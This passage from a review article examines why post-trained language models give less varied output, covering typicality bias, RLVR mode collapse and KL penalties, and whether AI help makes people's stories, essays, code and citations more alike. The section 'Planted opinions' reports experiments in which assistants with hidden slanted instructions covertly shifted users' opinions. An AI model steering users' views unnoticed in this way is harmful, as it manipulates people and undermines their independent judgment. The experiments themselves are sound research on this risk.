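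Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning narrowed Think's answers. They suppressed the written reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their measurements support this for most tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, near the base model's 0.353. The share of these summaries judged better than a reference fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the regained variety may have come from bad summaries.

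### Losing mistakes and losing ideas

Training can make a model's output less diverse by removing mistakes. If a base model gives eight right answers to a problem and eight different wrong ones, removing the wrong ones makes the set less varied without making it less useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 answers and once among only the correct ones. Removing mistakes cannot explain the part of the fall in diversity that remains among the correct answers.

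The table shows this for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
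| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues write that genuine narrowing accounts for 38% of the fall on MBPP. Their measurements imply that it accounts for 62% and that 38% is the remainder, so they appear to have swapped the two shares. The HumanEval result is weak because the base model solved only 14% of those problems at least once in 16 attempts, which leaves few sets of correct answers to compare.

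Variety among correct answers also has practical value. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were each right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

Stories and product ideas have no correct answers to check against, so this method cannot divide up their loss of variety. Some of the variety in the base model's stories may have come from incoherent ones that readers would not miss.

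### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that the raters who compare answers for preference training have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text even when an unfamiliar answer is equally good. They cite psychology research on why people like what they have seen before or can process easily.

Zhang and colleagues express the bias as an addition to the reward. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of answer y to a given prompt. They use this as a measure of how typical the answer is:

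reward(y) = true quality(y) + α × log p(y) + ε

The weight α says how much raters care about typicality, and ε is a noise term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Training then looks for a new distribution π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖p)

The KL term is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its strength. Developers need some such restraint because, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains, maximizing the reward alone makes the distribution collapse. The best solution to the penalized problem is

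π(y) = p(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write π* for this solution. The quantity being maximized can be rearranged as β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Now insert the biased reward. Since exp((α/β) × log p(y)) equals p(y) to the power α/β, and the shared noise cancels,

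π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1+α/β) × exp(true quality(y)/β)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so it cancels. Training therefore raises each base probability to the power 1+α/β, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive.

Suppose a base model proposes three equally good ideas 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two users receive the same idea rises from 38% to 64%, although raters never judged the most likely idea to be better. If the three ideas had started out equally likely, the bias would have changed nothing, because it can only amplify differences already in the base model.

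The formula uses the base model both to measure typicality and as the starting point for preference training. In practice, developers usually start preference training from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The bias then multiplies that model's probabilities by p(y)^(α/β), so it adds to any narrowing from fine-tuning.

### How strong is the bias?

The best evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5. For each increase of one standard deviation in typicality, the odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% to 47%.

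However, among equally correct answers, the more typical ones may also have been clearer or better organized, which would justify raters' preference for them. HelpSteer also gives little direct evidence about how people judge stories or inventions, because it consists of general assistant answers.

Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimates must be converted first. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole text. If rewards are on the same scale as in the fit, a β of 0.1 gives a power of 1.03, which would leave the 50%, 30% and 20% almost unchanged. A β of 0.001 gives a power of about 3.9. The same taste among raters can therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on how developers set the penalty.

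Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers could not match the answers in each pair for correctness, so some of the excess may be because better answers are also more probable. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in one of the datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

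Training can also favor typical text even if the raters are neutral. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict preferences, and they build it from a base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. The base model's tendencies can therefore affect the reward.

Preference training contributes more to the narrowing in some finished models than in others. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, had ten open models play many different individuals and asked them, for instance, which colour they associate with a word. Versions with preference training usually gave answers no more varied than versions without it, except for some Gemma models. On the colour task, even the versions without preference training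 gave less varied answers than people did.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss with Tulu 3, a family of open models. When they asked for poems, the diversity score fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 10.8 after preference training. Preference training about halved the remaining score, as expected from typicality bias, but most of the loss happened during the earlier fine-tuning.

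### Narrowing without any raters

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Their checker identifies which solution the model found, so different wording doesn't count as a different solution.

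Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem. Before and after training, they calculated the chance that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions. That chance fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

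d'Aliberti and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. In a simplified model of training, each possible answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Each round changes the score by

probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a model produces correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so A's score rises by 0.15 and B's by 0.10. Both solutions become more common, but A is now 1.58 times as likely as B, up from 1.5 times. The ratio grows again in the next round.

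Training can also miss rare solutions by chance. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 16 new answers per problem in each pass. A solution with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of such batches, and when it is missing, it gets no reinforcement. To break the loop, they stored one example of every correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. Both accuracy and variety improved, which is good evidence that the loop had caused much of the loss of variety.

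The seven leading models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave narrow ranges of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered a set of network-colouring problems correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. The companies have not published enough about how they trained these models to show that reinforcement learning is the cause. Network-colouring problems are also very different from creative writing, although both they and story prompts have many good answers.

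### Is the penalty to blame?

A common algorithmic explanation for narrowing is the direction of the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning on examples minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is large when the model misses something in the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the model produces something the target makes unlikely. A model can keep the reverse divergence fairly low by producing only outputs near one peak of the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing seen in reasoning models to the reverse divergence.

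In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object that this reasoning applies mainly to models too simple to represent several peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target under either form, so the result depends on whether the target itself has several peaks. They start from the same solution as the typicality derivation, p(y) × exp(reward(y)/β). If three ideas with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% earn exactly equal rewards, their probabilities stay the same whatever the value of β, so training doesn't narrow the set or make the rarest idea more likely.

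Small differences in reward can greatly change how often a model produces each idea. Suppose the idea at 20% earns 0.1 more than the other two. Its share rises to 40% with β at 0.1, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting for β, so even a trivial or mistaken difference between rewards could leave the model with a single idea.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends a version of the older explanation. Ideally, training would remove all wrong answers and keep the base model's proportions among the right ones, but a real language model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. Of the distributions it can represent, those with the fewest errors tend to concentrate on a few safe answers, and a weak penalty lets training move towards them. The disagreement with GX-Chen and colleagues is therefore about how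 flexible language models are in practice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward narrower output to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which cancels the advantage that common answers have in the feedback loop. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused that stage's loss of diversity on GSM8K.

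### Telling the explanations apart

These causes can all operate in the same model, but each would have a different effect on three equally good ideas that start at 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Cause | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Narrow example answers | The shares move towards those in the examples |
| Typicality bias with a power of 3 | 78%, 17% and 5% |
| Small errors in the reward, weak penalty | The idea with the highest reward takes nearly everything, even if it was rare |
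| Feedback loop | An idea with an early lead, usually the most common one, pulls ahead |

Researchers could check for typicality bias by comparing the probabilities of equally good answers before and after preference training. If typicality bias is the cause, training should raise the ratio of any two answers' probabilities to the same power. In the example, the most common idea starts out 2.5 times as likely as the rarest and ends up 15.6 times as likely, which is 2.5 cubed. Errors in the reward would change the ratios irregularly and would sometimes make a rare answer the most likely.

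Changing the penalty's strength would not separate typicality bias from reward errors, because a weaker penalty magnifies both. A more decisive experiment would train two assistants from the same starting model, one on the ordinary reward and one on a reward with the typicality term subtracted. If both narrowed equally, typicality bias could not be the main cause. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work. Their evidence shows that preference data favour typical text, but not how much of the narrowing in a finished assistant would disappear without that bias.

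## Which kinds of ideas do models favour?

To measure how far a model favours certain kinds of idea, researchers need to compare its output with a reference, such as people's answers to the same task. Explaining the bias takes further work, because it can come from the training data, post-training or the task itself.

### Digital answers to design problems

Carichon and colleagues built IDEAFix to test whether better prompts lead models to less conventional ideas. They wrote 81 design briefs: 26 for products, 15 for services, 26 for strategies and 14 for procedures. One brief asked for an irrigation system and another for political campaign messages. Each had a plain version and six versions with an added adjective, and these adjectives varied in how surprising they were for the subject. Five models answered the briefs under 25 prompts, some plain and others based on creativity methods such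 as brainstorming.

Short, blunt prompts that asked for ideas outside conventional categories, or invited "bold, unconventional, even absurd solutions", raised novelty more than most of the elaborate methods did. Surprising adjectives also raised novelty but made the ideas less varied. Whatever the prompt, the five models still resembled one another, and Carichon and colleagues describe their solutions as "heavily oriented toward digital and technological innovation".

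The evidence for that last remark is thin. It comes from a display of the 100 most frequent keywords in each model's ideas. Carichon and colleagues did not sort the ideas into digital and non-digital ones, so they give no figure for the lean towards digital ideas. They also collected no human answers to the same briefs for comparison. The display groups keywords by model, not by prompt, so it cannot show whether the prompts that raised novelty weakened the lean.

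Keyword counts can also make a model's ideas look more skewed than they are. If half of the ideas are apps and the other half are physical objects, each made of a different material, "app" will top the list, while "rope", "clay" and "bamboo" may not appear on it. Some of the briefs also invite digital answers, such as the one about buying a train ticket online, so people given the same briefs might propose just as many apps.

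### Indian writers with an American-leaning assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) did include a human comparison. The researchers recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, each at most ten words long, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

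Without instructions about culture, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food and Christmas first for a festival. Its suggestions usually adapted once a participant had typed something Indian.

The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Either group or both could have moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared aided writers from each country with unaided writers from the other. Suggestions brought the Indians' texts closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' texts closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

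Both shifts are small. The Indians' writing may have shifted more partly because they used the assistant more. It supplied about 53% of the characters in their texts, compared with 42% in the Americans'. The very small p-values are again weak evidence, because the pairs share texts.

Vocabulary gives clearer evidence of which group's writing moved towards the other's. Without suggestions, the Indians' vocabulary was less varied than the Americans' by 0.41 standard deviations. With suggestions, the gap almost disappeared because the Indians' writing, not the Americans', had changed. The two groups' emails also became harder to tell apart. A simple classifier could identify the writer's country for 83% of unaided emails but only 60% of aided ones. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the aided emails. Since the emails were about taking leave, a loss of references to Indian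 food or festivals is unlikely to explain the drop.

Two texts about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, illustrate the change. A participant without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. A participant with AI chose Diwali for its "lights and sweets" and described family gatherings, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Much of the second text could also describe Christmas, though it keeps some local detail, including the small lamps called diyas and the custom of cleaning or painting the house to welcome prosperity. Different people wrote the two texts, so the comparison can't show what the second participant would have written without AI.

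It is less certain that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians with AI suggestions named sushi as a favourite food, while none of those without suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, there would still be about a 21% chance that all three people who named sushi were in the AI group. The share of Indians choosing Christmas was similar without suggestions (12.5%) and with them (13.9%). The share choosing an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance in groups this small.

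Because Agarwal and colleagues assigned the suggestions at random, they can conclude that the suggestions changed the writing. But they tested only one assistant, so they cannot tell how much of the change came from its Western lean and how much would have come from any fluent English suggestions. Separating the two would require testing a second assistant with a different lean.

### Planted opinions

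In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without suggestions. The other two saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good when it made suggestions to one group, and that it is bad when it made them to the other.

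Separate judges rated the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted survey answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

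Members of the same group have since found similar effects on more contentious questions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Across two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted towards that position. Warning people that AI can make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

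The group's newest paper, *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), examines how suggestions enter the writing. The researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They sorted the suggestions and finished texts into 20 topics. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of what people wrote. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only words participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher.

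These odds partly reflect participants' influence on the assistant. It continued whatever a participant had just typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues therefore call their work "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids most of this problem and shows the same pattern. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided people did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

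The interviews suggest why writers accept an assistant's slant. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Participants checked whether they agreed with each suggestion, but this check does not reveal topics that the assistant left out. A designer who keeps every sound suggestion could be steered in the same way, although these experiments did not include design tasks.

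Researchers get stronger causal evidence by building a bias into an assistant than by observing one it already has. If they only observed that people who use a certain assistant write a lot about addiction, the assistant might have led the users to the topic, the users might have led the assistant to it, or the question might bring addiction to everyone's mind. When researchers choose the bias and randomly assign people to it, the groups are alike on average at the start, and the researchers know in advance which way each should move. Both groups also have an assistant, so comparing them cancels out any effect of simply having one, such as interruptions or faster writing. In the 2023 experiment, on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), each group's writing differed from unaided writing by about 0.29, in opposite directions. The gap of about 0.58 between the groups is therefore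 due to the bias.

The biases built into the models for these experiments were deliberately strong. Of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested, 86% supported the chosen side. The experiments show that a bias can pass from a model to its users, but the biases that ordinary assistants acquire in training may be much weaker.

### Older libraries and more Python

Models' preferences are easier to count in software, because code shows which language and libraries (packages of ready-made code) a program uses. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 small Python tasks without naming a library, and asked them to write the initial code for several larger projects.

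The models mostly chose established libraries, even where a newer one was gaining popularity faster among developers.

| Type of work | Established library | Share using it | Alternative | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation tasks | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

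Twist and colleagues measured popularity by the growth in stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fast-growing library isn't necessarily the better choice, and an older one may be more reliable. The reference solutions to the small tasks are a better basis for comparison. Models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The researchers had told the models to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, but they found similar preferences when they changed that instruction.

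The models favoured Python even more strongly. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because it runs slowly, and asked each of eight models for initial code 100 times per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. For a trading platform that had to react very quickly, seven of the eight models used mostly Python. None of the models ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety.

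The models could often name a more suitable language than the one they used. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language they mostly used in only 7 of the 40 cases. Ignorance of the alternatives therefore cannot fully explain the models' preference, and a model's recommendation is a poor guide to which language it will use.

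Most of these models' training data is not public, so Twist and colleagues can only infer why the models favour Python. They point out that Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of the site's code should have given a more balanced result. They suspect that the models' developers selected extra Python for training or encouraged its use in post-training.

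The narrowing described in the previous section could also explain this. For example, the code in a model's training data might be 40% Python and 20% each of three other languages. If post-training raises each language's probability to the power of 3, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, Python's share climbs to 73%. The model would write mostly Python even though most of its training code was in other languages. A strong bias in a model's output is therefore weak evidence of an equally strong bias in its training data.

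These tests started from an empty file. Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents, which work inside existing projects, use a wider range of libraries.

### Which research gets cited

Researchers who use a model to review the literature may build on whatever it cites. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. The models also favoured papers that are free to read, which made up 77% to 92% of their citations but roughly 50% to 55% of the published literature.

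The first comparison overstates the models' lean towards famous papers, because people's reference lists favour famous papers too. If nine papers have 50 citations each and a tenth has 1,000, the median paper has 50 citations, but 69% of all citations go to the tenth. Judged against the median paper, the people who made those citations would also look heavily biased. A fairer comparison is with the papers that people cite when they write on the same subject.

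Comparisons with human citations have produced conflicting results about whether models favour newer or older papers. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models favoured recent papers. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models cited older papers than human authors did, especially when the citation contrasted one piece of work with another. For these contrasting citations, GPT-5.1's choices were on average 2.8 years older than the human authors' choices, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 3.1 years older. Any preference for newer or older research may therefore depend on the model and the purpose of the citation.

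A paper's fame, age and content are usually correlated, so Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues separated them in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026). They took 120 real papers about knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another, and kept the titles and abstracts. They replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then wrote short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model saw a random 30 of the papers and could cite at most ten.

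The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. The models also largely favoured the same papers, and models from different companies overlapped almost as much as models from the same company. Since the usual signs of prestige were missing, the models must have been responding to something in the titles and abstracts.

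Eight human experts did part of the same task and showed no comparable shared preference. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, against the 18.7% expected by chance for the prompts they completed. On the same prompts, the models' share ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. However, one expert did most of the human work, and the experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote about them. The models' choices remained concentrated when they only had to select papers.

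Even this well-controlled preference has no confirmed cause. The models may have learned during training which papers researchers tend to cite, or they may all recognise the style of a citable abstract. Alemohammad and colleagues say their results fit either explanation.

### Customers, markets and the people behind the training text

If models favour certain business ideas, they could influence which customers a new company serves. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 112 articles and warn that founders who use AI may pursue opportunities that suit some audiences while missing the needs of less visible groups. Their evidence for this concerns values and opinions, not products or markets. One study they cite compared GPT models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated moral concern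 in some Western countries, such as Australia and Canada, and underestimated it in some other countries, such as Indonesia and Nigeria. A model that misjudges Nigerians' moral values may also misjudge what they would buy, but the study did not test this.

(One experiment in the review did look at the direction of product ideas, and found that AI led technical and commercial staff to propose solutions that balanced both concerns.)

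Lu and colleagues attribute these leanings to the people who write the training text. Developers sometimes train models on Reddit, a discussion site whose users are disproportionately young and male, and on Wikipedia, whose editors are mostly men. Filtering the text before training may further reduce the amount of writing by marginalised groups. This explanation is reasonable, but counting contributors is not enough to establish it. The over-represented groups would also have to write about different needs or products from other groups, their text would have to influence training enough to change the model's suggestions, and that change would have to remain after post-training.

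Some findings are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that models poorly represented the opinions of Americans aged 65 or over, even when the prompt asked for that group's views. The training data could be responsible if older people write less of the text online, but post-training could also be responsible if the people who rated the answers were mostly younger. To distinguish between these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text, or trace particular outputs back to the training examples that influenced them.

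## Do people who create with a model produce more similar work?

Users can reject or rewrite a model's suggestions, so only experiments with people can show whether its narrow output makes their work more alike. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, tested this with short stories.

### Better stories that are more alike

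Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned the setting and the amount of help available. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Every request for a given setting used the same prompt, and writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Of the people offered help, 88% requested at least one idea, and those allowed five requested 2.55 on average.

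Another 600 people rated up to six stories each, without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas. They rated the stories for novelty and for usefulness, which meant that a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. Stories by writers who could get five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone, or about 0.3 and 0.5 points higher on nine-point scales. Access to a single idea raised the scores less, by 5.4% and 3.7%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on the divergent association test, in which people name unrelated words. High scorers' stories got good ratings with or without AI.

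Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, and multiplied the cosine similarity by 100. Stories by people working alone averaged 89.96. Access to one AI idea raised the average by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

Doshi and Hauser express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, which are shares of the range between the least and the most typical story in the group without AI. That range was 8.10 points (0.87 / 8.10 = 10.7%). The percentages are easy to misread as increases in the similarity score itself, which rose by only about 1%. Even Wan and Kalman (2025), who repeated the experiment with different AI ideas in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, describe the scores as rising by 10.7% and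 8.9%.

The range is also an unreliable measure because it depends on only two stories. One very odd story in the group without AI would have widened the range and made both percentages smaller. The standard deviation uses every story, and the standard errors that Doshi and Hauser reported imply that it was about 1.6 points. The stories therefore became more similar by roughly half a standard deviation.

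The scores are all close to 90 partly because averaging many embeddings cancels out what is unique to each story, so a story resembles the average of its group more than any other single story. In Wan and Kalman's experiment, unaided stories scored 90.6 against their group's average but only 82.7 against one another.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer gains from using AI, but if everyone uses it, the stories become less distinct. Their experiment supports both claims, but it didn't test whether the similarity would eventually harm the writers. Each rater saw only a few stories, two from each setting, so they had little chance to grow tired of a repeated plot.

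### Toys, gifts and other everyday problems

Doshi and Hauser's writers all relied on one fixed request to the model. In Lee and Chung's experiments, people could ask ChatGPT whatever they liked about small creative problems, such as choosing a present or reusing an old object. They mainly found that ChatGPT improved individual ideas. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced the main results with the original data and code.

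Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch analyzed the ideas from five of these experiments as sets. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of their business school, ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. The comparisons come from only five experiments, so they are not 45 independent tests, but they do show that the result holds for different ways of measuring similarity.

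The brick-and-fan toy task gave the most extreme result, with only 6% of ideas unique among people using ChatGPT, compared with 100% among people without it. This measure is strict, because an idea doesn't count as unique if even one other person has the same concept, which becomes more likely as the group grows. The task also left users little to add, since a short toy idea from ChatGPT is already a complete answer, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers had to turn a summary into a story in their own words.

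Diversity did not clearly fall in one of the five experiments. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the task in that experiment was so restrictive that people gave similar answers even without AI.

Some of the similarity came from the users, who often typed similar requests. That makes it harder to attribute the similarity to the model alone, but people also tend to type similar requests when nobody tells them what to type.

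Some of Lee and Chung's participants could search the web instead of using ChatGPT, which helps test whether any outside help makes people's ideas more alike. Axios reported that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the largest number of distinct concepts. People who search for toys will probably open different pages, while those who ask ChatGPT all draw on the same distribution of answers.

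*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024) compares ChatGPT with a creativity tool that did not use AI. The 36 participants produced 1,271 ideas in four tasks, using ChatGPT for half the tasks and the other tool for the rest. Ideas from different people were more alike when they used ChatGPT. But each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool, so participants could not have noticed the overlap from their own work.

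### Essays by people and essays by GPT-4

*Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, analysed 2,200 college admissions essays and compared essays written by people with essays written entirely by GPT-4. That comparison does not show whether people who write with a model produce more similar work.

The diversity growth rate measures how much new content each additional essay adds to a pool. It can reveal more than the average similarity of two essays, as a simplified example shows. Suppose every essay has one theme, drawn from 50 equally common themes if a person writes it and from 10 if a model does.

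| Essays in the pool | Expected themes, people | Expected themes, model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 9.9 |

With five essays each, the human and model pools look almost equally varied. After 20, the next essay has a 67% chance of adding a new theme if a person writes it and a 12% chance if the model does. In the real essays, too, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the pool grew. Changing the prompts and the model's settings did not remove the gap.

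According to a column in the Greek newspaper To Vima, students in an experiment described in *Impersonal Statements* uploaded admissions essays written before 2022 and had AI either revise them or write new ones. Both kinds of AI essay had more varied words but less varied ideas than the originals, the same combination that Karouzos and colleagues found in stories by Olmo 3. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the ones AI wrote from scratch. Comparisons with a model working alone, such as Moon and colleagues' study, therefore probably overstate how much diversity is lost when people use a model to improve their own drafts.

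### How large is the effect on average?

Two research teams have combined results from several studies. One of them, De Rooij and Biskjaer, found 19 studies with 61 measurements of how generative AI affects the similarity of creative work (*Does generative AI make us think alike?*, 2026). Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = .334 toward greater similarity.

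The statistic d is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation within them. AI-assisted works were thus about a third of a standard deviation more similar to one another than unassisted works were. If the similarity scores in each group are normally distributed and you pick one work from each at random, the assisted work will be the more typical of its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The groups overlap so much that nobody could reliably identify the AI-assisted works by how typical they were.

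Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine studies that used different scales, but the result doesn't show how much diversity people lost. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, half a standard deviation was a change of about 1% in cosine similarity. On a task where unaided people's scores vary more, half a standard deviation would be a larger change.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger effect on diversity. People working with AI were slightly more creative than people working alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples. The minus sign means diversity fell, while de Rooij and Biskjaer's positive number means similarity rose, so the two reviews agree on the direction. On the same assumptions as before, a g of −0.86 means the assisted work would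 be the more typical of the two about 73% of the time.

The larger figure rests on little evidence, because Holzner and colleagues had only six measurements of diversity from four studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40, and about 94% of the variation between the measurements reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Without one outlying result, the average effect shrinks to −0.66. Two of the six measurements come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and each shows an effect of roughly half a standard deviation, which is smaller than the average.

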